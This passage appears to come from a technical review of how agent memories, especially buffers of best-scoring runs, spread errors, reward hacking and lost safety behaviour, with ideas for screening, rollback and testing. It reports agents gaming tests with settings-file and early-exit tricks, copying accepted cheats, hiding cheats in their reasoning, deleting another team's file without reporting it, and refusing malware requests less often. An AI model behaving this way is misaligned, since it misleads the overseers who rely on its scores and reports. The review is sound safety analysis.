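|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
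| Add all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run made the first two agents perform worse than storing no new ones, while the strict filter helped all three. The differences for the network agent are small for a test of 1,200 cases. A best-run buffer with a reliable checker most resembles the strict filter, so these results support keeping only successes. With an unreliable checker, the buffer resembles the coarse filter, which made AgentDriver perform worse than it did with only its original 180 records.

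Xiong and colleagues explain the results by a tendency they call experience-following. The more closely a stored task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This relationship is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. They also measured it using running averages of the two similarities, which can rise together just because the memory is growing.

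Their experiment with corrected memories is more convincing. For AgentDriver, they retrieved the same past situations but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones. Performance was immediately better under every rule for adding records, so errors in the stored paths had been hurting performance. With "add all" and the coarse filter, the gap kept growing as flawed outputs became examples for later tasks. Separately, when they added random errors to the initial memory, performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

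With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct paths. This is surprising because many of the stored paths were still imperfect. The filter accepted any path whose average distance from the correct one was below 2.5 metres. Evidently, small errors need not build up if the filter keeps out large ones. This may not hold for long runs with a single final score, because a serious mistake in the middle can leave the score unchanged.

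### Deleting bad records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting records. The first removed records that the harness had rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The second removed any record that the harness had used at least five times with poor results on average. With the second rule, they judged records by their later effects, much as Sarukkai and colleagues did.

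| Deletion rule, with the strict filter | EHRAgent | Records left | CIC-IoT | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 1,012 | 63.3% | 860 |
| Rarely used | 39.0% | 302 | 61.8% | 148 |
| Poor later results | 42.7% | 784 | 67.7% | 755 |
| Both | 42.9% | 248 | 63.5% | 82 |

For EHRAgent, using both rules removed three-quarters of the records and still raised accuracy by four points. Many of the records deleted for poor results had looked like good matches, but the agent's output had little in common with theirs. The researchers suggest that such records give the agent little guidance, so it relies on its own reasoning.

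Deleting records works only as well as the judge that evaluates their results. When a language model decided which results were good, deleting records with poor later results cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and AgentDriver's success rate from 37.0% to 34.0%. A best-run buffer with a fixed score has the opposite problem, since a record keeps its score whatever results follow its use.

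### Lessons that write themselves again

Mistakes can last even longer in a memory of written lessons. Researchers still often compare new systems with two early ones, Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) and ExpeL (Zhao et al.). In Reflexion, after a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. ExpeL collects runs from many practice tasks, compares successes with failures, and writes general rules for use on new tasks.

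A mistaken rule can affect more tasks than a mistaken step in a stored run, because the model may apply the rule to any task that seems to fit.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such a rule might continue to affect an agent after it is deleted. Suppose the size filter malfunctions once and hides a pair of shoes that is in stock. The model writes the lesson "do not use the size filter". Later runs follow it and check sizes by opening product pages one by one, and some of them succeed. When the model next writes lessons from these successes, none of which used the filter, it recommends checking sizes on the product pages. If a developer then deletes the original lesson, the runs that followed it and the second lesson are still in the memory. Since no agent has used the filter in the meantime, the memory contains no evidence that it works.

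Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction and break it into three chances. Let a be the chance that the runs used to write a new lesson came from an agent that was following a bad one, b the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and d the chance that the harness stores it. A round of writing adds another bad lesson with a probability of at least

a × b × d

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 18%. The formula describes a single round and doesn't predict whether errors multiply over time. A developer could block this route by reducing any one of the three factors to zero.

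### Four ways to remember

Wang and colleagues compared four memory designs. One stores raw runs, one stores lessons, and one stores both. The fourth stores raw runs and retrieves up to five of them before a task. The harness then either shows the model these runs or has it write advice from them, and discards any advice when the task ends. A version of the UCB rule chooses between showing the runs and three styles of advice, one of which draws lessons from failures.

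Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and the researchers tested it on separate tasks with its memory frozen. They used three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table gives the success rate averaged over all nine combinations of model and benchmark, along with four of the individual results.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | Gemma 4, ScienceWorld | Gemma 4, ALFWorld | Average of nine |
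|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 29.3% | 44.2% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Reflexion | 22.8% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 52.9% |
| ExpeL | 5.0% | 7.2% | 51.3% | 96.7% | 45.0% |
| Raw runs | 20.0% | 41.6% | 51.7% | 96.0% | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 18.9% | 42.7% | 46.7% | 92.7% | 49.0% |
| Both | 7.2% | 33.3% | 56.3% | 95.3% | 49.3% |
| Temporary lessons | 30.6% | 54.7% | 54.1% | 97.3% | 59.9% |

Temporary lessons did best in seven of the nine combinations. Storing both runs and lessons did slightly better with Gemma on ScienceWorld, and Reflexion did slightly better with Gemma on ALFWorld, but both differences are within the variation between repeats. Raw runs beat stored lessons in seven of the nine combinations, which is encouraging for a best-run buffer. However, such a buffer is more selective than the raw-run memory tested here, which also includes failures.

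The worst results may also be due to the agent stopping too early. On ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout made only about 1.2 model calls per task when its memory held both runs and lessons, compared with 5.3 when it held raw runs alone. But short runs can't be the whole explanation, because with lessons alone it made about 1.3 calls per task and still succeeded on 18.9% of tasks.

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of storage better by taking the temporary design and changing only whether the harness kept the lessons afterwards. Keeping them lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop. This is good evidence against keeping every lesson, at least with these models. It doesn't show that stored lessons do harm by leading to more lessons like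 them, because old lessons may also be irrelevant to the new task or crowd out better examples.

### How strong is the evidence for error reproduction?

To check directly whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons, the researchers traced which stored lessons were in the prompt for each run, and which runs the model later used to write new lessons. They flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six combinations they examined, lessons descended from a flagged one were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap, for Llama on ALFWorld, was 55 percentage points.

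This evidence is only an association. Lessons about a difficult kind of task, and their descendants, will tend to coincide with failure even if all are correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they give no group sizes or reliable error ranges. Errors may plausibly pass from a lesson to its descendants this way, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

A direct test would be to plant a known false rule, let the agent work for a while, delete the rule and check whether the model writes it again. Wang and colleagues planted false rules in one experiment on 30 AppWorld tasks, but measured only their immediate effect. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with false ones. The false rules therefore lowered its total by about one task, much less than the correct rules raised it.

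Deleting weak lessons and checking new ones had mixed results. The researchers adapted AutoRefine, a system that scores lessons by the success of the tasks that used them, and had it delete the worst 20% of eligible lessons every second round. It beat the plain lesson memory in one of six combinations, tied in one and did worse in four, though it also chose lessons differently. When GPT-5.5 checked each lesson before storage, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to the temporary design lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so even lessons that pass a check can reduce success.

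If a developer removes a flawed shoe purchase from a best-run buffer, the four purchases that the agent modelled on it may remain, with the same flaw. A harness can make these traceable by recording which runs were in the prompt when the agent produced each new one. The developer could then remove all five, losing their good steps as well, or rerun the task a few times with none of them in the prompt and see whether the agent does any worse.

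## Reward hacking, loss of safety behaviour and oversight of the memory

The fifth premise was that the score measures what people want. It fails under reward hacking, where an agent raises the score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. A run can outscore every legitimate one because of this flaw, and the harness then keeps it in the buffer and shows it to the model as an example of good work.

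Suppose the agent finds a staff discount code in the text of one of the shop's pages. The code brings a pair that costs too much under the price limit, so the agent orders the first pair in the right size and finishes in 12 steps. Each step takes 0.01 off the score, so this run scores 0.88, while a 40-step run without the code scores 0.60. The checker looks only at the final order, so misusing the code doesn't affect the score. Four more runs like this one would fill a five-slot buffer.

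Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a similar case from tests by the security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. If runs were scored by the amount of space they freed, a best-run buffer would probably rank this one near the top.

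### How soon a cheat reaches the buffer

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 it was 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If a model cheats with probability p in each run, the chance of at least one cheat in 50 runs is

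1 − (1 − p)^50

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 98% |

The last column is only an illustration, which assumes that runs are independent, that the agent is equally likely to cheat in each, and that the developer's task tempts it as much as Gray Swan's average scenario does. Many ordinary tasks offer no easy way to cheat. The averages may also hide large differences between scenarios. An agent that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would also have a rate of 8%, but 50 attempts at a single task would then contain either 50 cheats or none. Runs stop being independent once a cheat is stored, because it influences later runs, but this doesn't affect the chance of the first cheat.

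Keeping only successful runs raises the share of cheats. Suppose that a share c of runs cheat and always pass, and that honest runs pass with probability p. The share of cheats among the successes is then

c / (c + (1 − c) × p)

If an agent cheats in 8% of its runs, cheats make up 22% of the successes on a hard task where honest runs pass 30% of the time, but only 9% on an easy task where honest runs pass 90% of the time.

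Success conditioning, the idealized method of imitating every successful run, would reinforce the cheat like any other useful action. On the hard task, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. An agent that initially cheats in 0.8% of its runs would cheat in half of them after four rounds. A real model copies less faithfully, but selecting successful runs still favours cheating.

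Audits of real runs have found that many successful runs cheated. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the puzzle honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the file that held the answer. If a harness picked five of these passing runs at random, it would pick at least one cheat 90% of the time. Cheating is unusually easy on puzzles with published solutions, so the share of passes that involve cheating is probably much lower for most work. Kouremetis also cites an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same kind of puzzle.

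Under the strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the models' "cheat propensity", as Kouremetis calls it, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four models cheated more with anti-cheating instructions than without them.

### What a model does with a stored cheat

Earlier work has already found reward hacking without any weight training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, credit Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) with showing that feedback loops can cause reward hacking through the prompt alone. McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) studied specification gaming, another name for much the same behaviour, in models that reflect on earlier attempts in their prompt.

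Recent experiments test this on much newer models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task properly. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone.

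Other agents first saw a file of earlier submissions, with each one marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Vaid varied how many of these were cheats:

| Model | No cheats in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example was therefore enough to make cheating the usual response. Luna's cheating rate was already 44% without any cheats in the file, far above the 7% for agents working alone. In another experiment, the sentence explaining that passing code would be accepted raised cheating by itself. A best-run buffer implies something similar, since runs are included because they scored well.

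These submissions came from other agents. In the version closest to a best-run buffer, the file presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Luna then cheated in 72 of 84 cases, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate.

An agent cannot pass honestly in this design, so a buffer of passing runs would contain only cheats. Most real checkers accept correct work, so honest examples would compete with the dishonest ones. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

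Hu and colleagues tested whether a cheat carries over to other tasks when honest solutions are possible. They trained small models with a flawed test program until the models learned to cheat it. They then gave other agents three to ten of these models' passing programs, written for different tasks, as references for a new problem. One trick uses a settings file to make failed tests show up as passed, and another ends the program early with a signal that it succeeded. The table shows how often agents with ten references cheated the same way.

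| Model | Settings-file trick | Early-exit trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers suggest that agents copied the settings-file trick more often than the sudden exit because a settings file looks like an ordinary part of testing, while a sudden exit seems unrelated to the problem. Most of the small models they tested hardly copied either trick, perhaps because they couldn't. GPT-5.5 resisted at first, but when its first program failed and it could use the error messages to revise the code, it used the settings-file trick about 25% of the time.

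### When stored cheats multiply

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Suppose that each agent sees k randomly chosen passing programs, and that a small share x of all passing programs are cheats. The chance that an agent sees exactly one cheat is then about kx. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it successfully with probability θ, about kxθ of all attempts produce a new cheat that passes. Honest attempts pass with probability u, so the share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is about

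x × kθ/u

The share of cheats in the store grows if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, kθ/u is 0.31 on an easy task with an 80% honest success rate, so the cheats die out. On a hard task with a 20% honest success rate, it is 1.25, and the cheats spread because there are fewer honest successes to dilute them.

In the experiments, each agent took its examples from the passing programs of the agent before it. Across all problems, honest programs generally diluted the cheats. But on problems that a model solved in one attempt at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheating agent had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit trick became more common along the chain, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

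The formula assumes random selection and no new cheats. A best-run buffer selects runs by score, so a cheat that outscores honest runs should spread faster than the formula predicts. If the cheat only ties with honest runs, as it would under a pass-or-fail score, how fast it spreads also depends on how the buffer breaks ties.

### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

InternetUA describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned reward hacking through changes to their weights went on to more serious misconduct. Replaying a run that cheated in an agent's prompt might have a similar effect, but so far the evidence shows only more cheating on similar tasks.

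After agents had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, Vaid gave them a second problem with an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started the first problem with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The notes increased cheating much less than the full conversation did, so a memory of lessons may pass on less cheating than stored runs. However, both problems had the same kind of faulty test, and Vaid describes whether a shared memory causes lasting misalignment as an open question.

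### Harmless memories and lost refusals

A memory can weaken safety behaviour even if it contains no cheating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes strategies from its past runs and reads them before later tasks. Its memory holds these lessons rather than whole runs. The agent practised for three rounds on 50 software-repair problems, and the researchers saved its final memory. The weights of the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change.

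They then gave the model 160 instructions to write malicious software, with and without this memory in its prompt. In a third version, they described the memories in the prompt as "for reference only" and told the model to decide independently.

| Prompt | Requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With memory, marked as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

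With the memory, about a quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successes. The reminder recovered roughly a quarter of the lost refusals.

This is a large drop for a memory made from ordinary repair work, but its cause is uncertain. The prompt with the memory also told the model to use what it had learned from earlier successful tasks to complete the current one. With many completed coding jobs in its prompt, the model may treat a request for malware as another job. A control prompt with the same instruction, but with unrelated text of equal length in place of the memory, would help to separate the effect of the memory from that of a long prompt telling the model to complete the task.

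*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026) in which experience from harmless tasks alone made agents less safe. Adding experiences of refusal reduced the loss of safety but also made the agents refuse too much. A refusal normally earns no reward, so a best-run buffer will rarely contain one, and almost every example in it will show an agent carrying out its instructions.

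### Refunds, reassurance and high ratings

In their second set of experiments, Shao and colleagues studied reward hacking using the memory format of AgentNet, a system that saves successful and failed runs and puts relevant ones in the prompt. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and wrote the memories by hand. Each case had three past successes, three past failures and a new request. The memory also listed how often each action had succeeded. In the customer-service prompt, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90.

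In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In customer service, an agent might offer a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one, because refunds had coincided with high ratings in the past. The judge's instructions included an example from finance, in which dangerous investment advice had a good record.

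None of the seven models acted unsafely without a memory. With a memory, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action that had succeeded in the past in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Marking the memories as reference-only reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The researchers built these memories to make a bad action look good, so the experiment measures how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often an agent would create one. The prompts also encouraged the models to pursue a high score. For example, the customer-service agent was named "CS-Optimizer-9000". Still, a best-run buffer would have made these cases worse in one respect, because it would have removed the failures and left only the successes for the model to copy.

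Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B to see whether an agent would build such a memory by itself. The agent started with no stored experiences. A simulated customer rated each reply, and every ten rounds the researchers tested the agent on the same ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

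One lucky rating may therefore be enough to change an agent's behaviour. However, ten requests give only a rough measurement, and the sudden change comes from a single simulated history. It is also unclear how the customer decided on a rating. The rating instructions printed in the paper are for a sales test, and they give high scores only to a representative who lies about what a drone can do, so an agent rated this way would be learning to lie because its score rewards lying.

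### Can an outside model keep the agent on course?

Shi and colleagues tested a supervising model on two systems, AZR and R-Zero, that train themselves on problems they invent. The supervisor, a separate Qwen model, reviewed the invented problems, the reasoning, the answers and the test results. It pointed out errors and risks without giving correct answers. A summary of its comments went into the prompt for the following steps, while training kept updating the weights.

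Afterwards, the researchers used Shao and colleagues' test to measure how often each model resisted a misleading memory. They also tried fixed safety instructions without the supervisor.

| Model | Before training | After training | With fixed instructions | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion weights | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| R-Zero, 8 billion weights | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
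| AZR, 7 billion weights | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| AZR coding model, 14 billion weights | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |

The supervisor helped the two R-Zero models most. All the published rates are multiples of 1/41, so the test apparently has about 41 cases. If so, the supervisor outperformed fixed instructions by six and twelve cases for the R-Zero models, but by only one or two for the AZR models, including two smaller coding models not in the table.

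The results also show that training can make a model more vulnerable to a bad memory, so a developer who replaces the buffer with weight training may not avoid the problem. They are only indirect evidence about supervising a frozen model, because the supervisor's comments influenced the training. For a best-run buffer, the closest equivalent of the supervisor would be an outside model that reviews each run before the harness stores it.

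### Reading, editing and restoring a memory

Storing an agent's memory as text makes oversight easier. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes experience that people can read and edit from experience absorbed into a model's weights. A developer who notices the staff discount code in a stored run can delete that run immediately. Nobody can remove the same lesson from a model's weights as cleanly. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this also discards everything the model has learned since.

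Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, saved versions of its state, and a tested way to return to a version known to be safe. In their simulation, this would have meant restoring the memory from round 50. Restoring the memory doesn't undo refunds the agent has already paid. Runs that followed the bad example can also remain in memory after that example is deleted, as with mistaken lessons.

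A small buffer is also much easier to inspect than a large store. A person can read the records of five shoe purchases, each 40 steps long, in an afternoon. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that large text memories are hard to check and can fill up with outdated or contradictory entries. Its method stores experience as program code, which a computer can at least run.

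Reading a record may not reveal how it affects the model. The refund that changed the service agent's behaviour would have looked like a single generous decision. The repair strategies that came before the drop in refusals were about fixing software. To find a record's effect, a developer has to compare the agent's behaviour with and without it.

The agent's own explanation can also mislead. Four small models learned to cheat in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Two of them concealed or excused the cheat in about 30% of their written reasoning, and the other two did so almost every time. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed many of these cheats, although they were plain in the code.

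Anyone who can write to the agent's memory could plant harmful records in it, so developers should restrict write access as strictly as access to the agent's instructions.

### Checking how a run earned its score

A harness can screen runs before storing them. The best check is often a second score the agent can't influence. Hu and colleagues ran each program again outside the flawed test software and compared its answers with the correct ones. They counted a pass as a cheat if the program failed this stricter test and contained one of the known tricks. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the shoe purchase, a second check could compare the price paid with the public price and flag any unexplained discount.

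Many tasks have no second score, so a reviewer has to examine the run itself. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to read an agent's complete reasoning and actions and label the whole run and individual steps. The institute counts it as cheating when a model goes beyond the scope of the task or breaks the rules. Reviewers need clear rules to apply this definition. If nobody has told the shopping agent which discount codes it may use, a reviewer can't reliably decide whether it broke a rule.

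AISI warns that its monitor misses some cases of cheating. When NIST reviewed agent runs, people confirmed each successful cheat that its software found, but NIST says the software may have overlooked others. Asking the agent is even less reliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and, when asked about it afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time.

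The reviewer should probably not see the score. When Hu and colleagues showed reviewing models that a program had passed its tests, most of them approved more cheats. The reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the best reviewers rejected some correct programs. A strict reviewer is usually still better for a buffer, because a false rejection loses one good example, while a missed cheat may influence hundreds of later runs.

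Even a good screen lets some cheats through. If 37.1% of passing runs were cheats, as in Kouremetis's figure, and a reviewer caught 90% of them without rejecting any honest runs, cheats would still make up 5.6% of the approved runs. A buffer of five approved runs would then have about a 25% chance of containing at least one cheat. The cheats that get through will also tend to be those that look most legitimate.

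Screening a best-run buffer takes little work because most runs never enter it. If scores arrive in random order with no ties, a buffer with five slots admits about 28 of the first 500 runs. An agent that keeps improving would add more, but still far fewer than the total number of runs.

A rejected run should be removed from the prompt, not just marked as rejected. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and the file the agents read marked nearly all the others as rejected. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. In another, a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents can't copy a cheat they never see, though Vaid didn't test removing it from the file.

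Each stored run needs a record of its date and the versions of the model and the checker, along with the list of earlier runs that were in its prompt. If the developer later changes the checker to reject staff discount codes, the harness can use this record to find the runs scored under the old rules and score them again, if it kept enough of each run.

### Testing the agent with its memory

Developers usually test a model before release, but an agent with a growing memory may behave differently a week later. Vaid found that GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated on its own but nearly always cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, so a test without the memory can reveal little about how an agent will behave with it. The paper on *ExpHarness*, itself a memory system for frozen models, acknowledges that fixed weights don't guarantee safe behaviour when an agent acts on retrieved experience.

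Shao and colleagues therefore recommend running a set of safety tests on every change before it takes effect. For a best-run buffer, the harness could test each new version on requests the agent should refuse, tasks that are easy to cheat on, and ordinary work. It could then compare the results with those from the previous version and from the same model without a memory.

These tests need enough cases to detect rare failures. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of relevant cases has a 35% chance of passing a test with ten cases, but only a 0.5% chance with 50. Buffers that change after nearly every run would require a lot of testing, so a developer might update the buffer in batches and test once per batch.

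A store is harder to test when the harness retrieves different runs for each task. A bad record has no effect until it is retrieved, and a fixed set of test requests may never trigger that retrieval. The developer would have to write test cases that resemble the stored runs, or put each new record directly in the prompt and see what changes.

### Private data

A complete record of a shoe purchase may include the customer's name, address, order history and part of a card number. If the harness copies that record into another customer's prompt, the agent could reveal these details or use the wrong address. A shop that uses an outside model provider also sends the first customer's data to that provider again with every call that includes the record.

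Shao and colleagues advise developers to remove personal information automatically and keep only what the agent needs. One of their tests suggests that automatic removal can fail. An agent wrote a program to strip personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data, and later reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

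Privacy can also conflict with the need for a permanent log. If the log contains whole runs, a customer's purchase stays in the log after a developer deletes it from the buffer. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping personal details in a separate store and logging only a reference to them. Replacing the details with placeholders before storage is simpler, and the agent doesn't need a previous customer's address to learn how to use the size filter.
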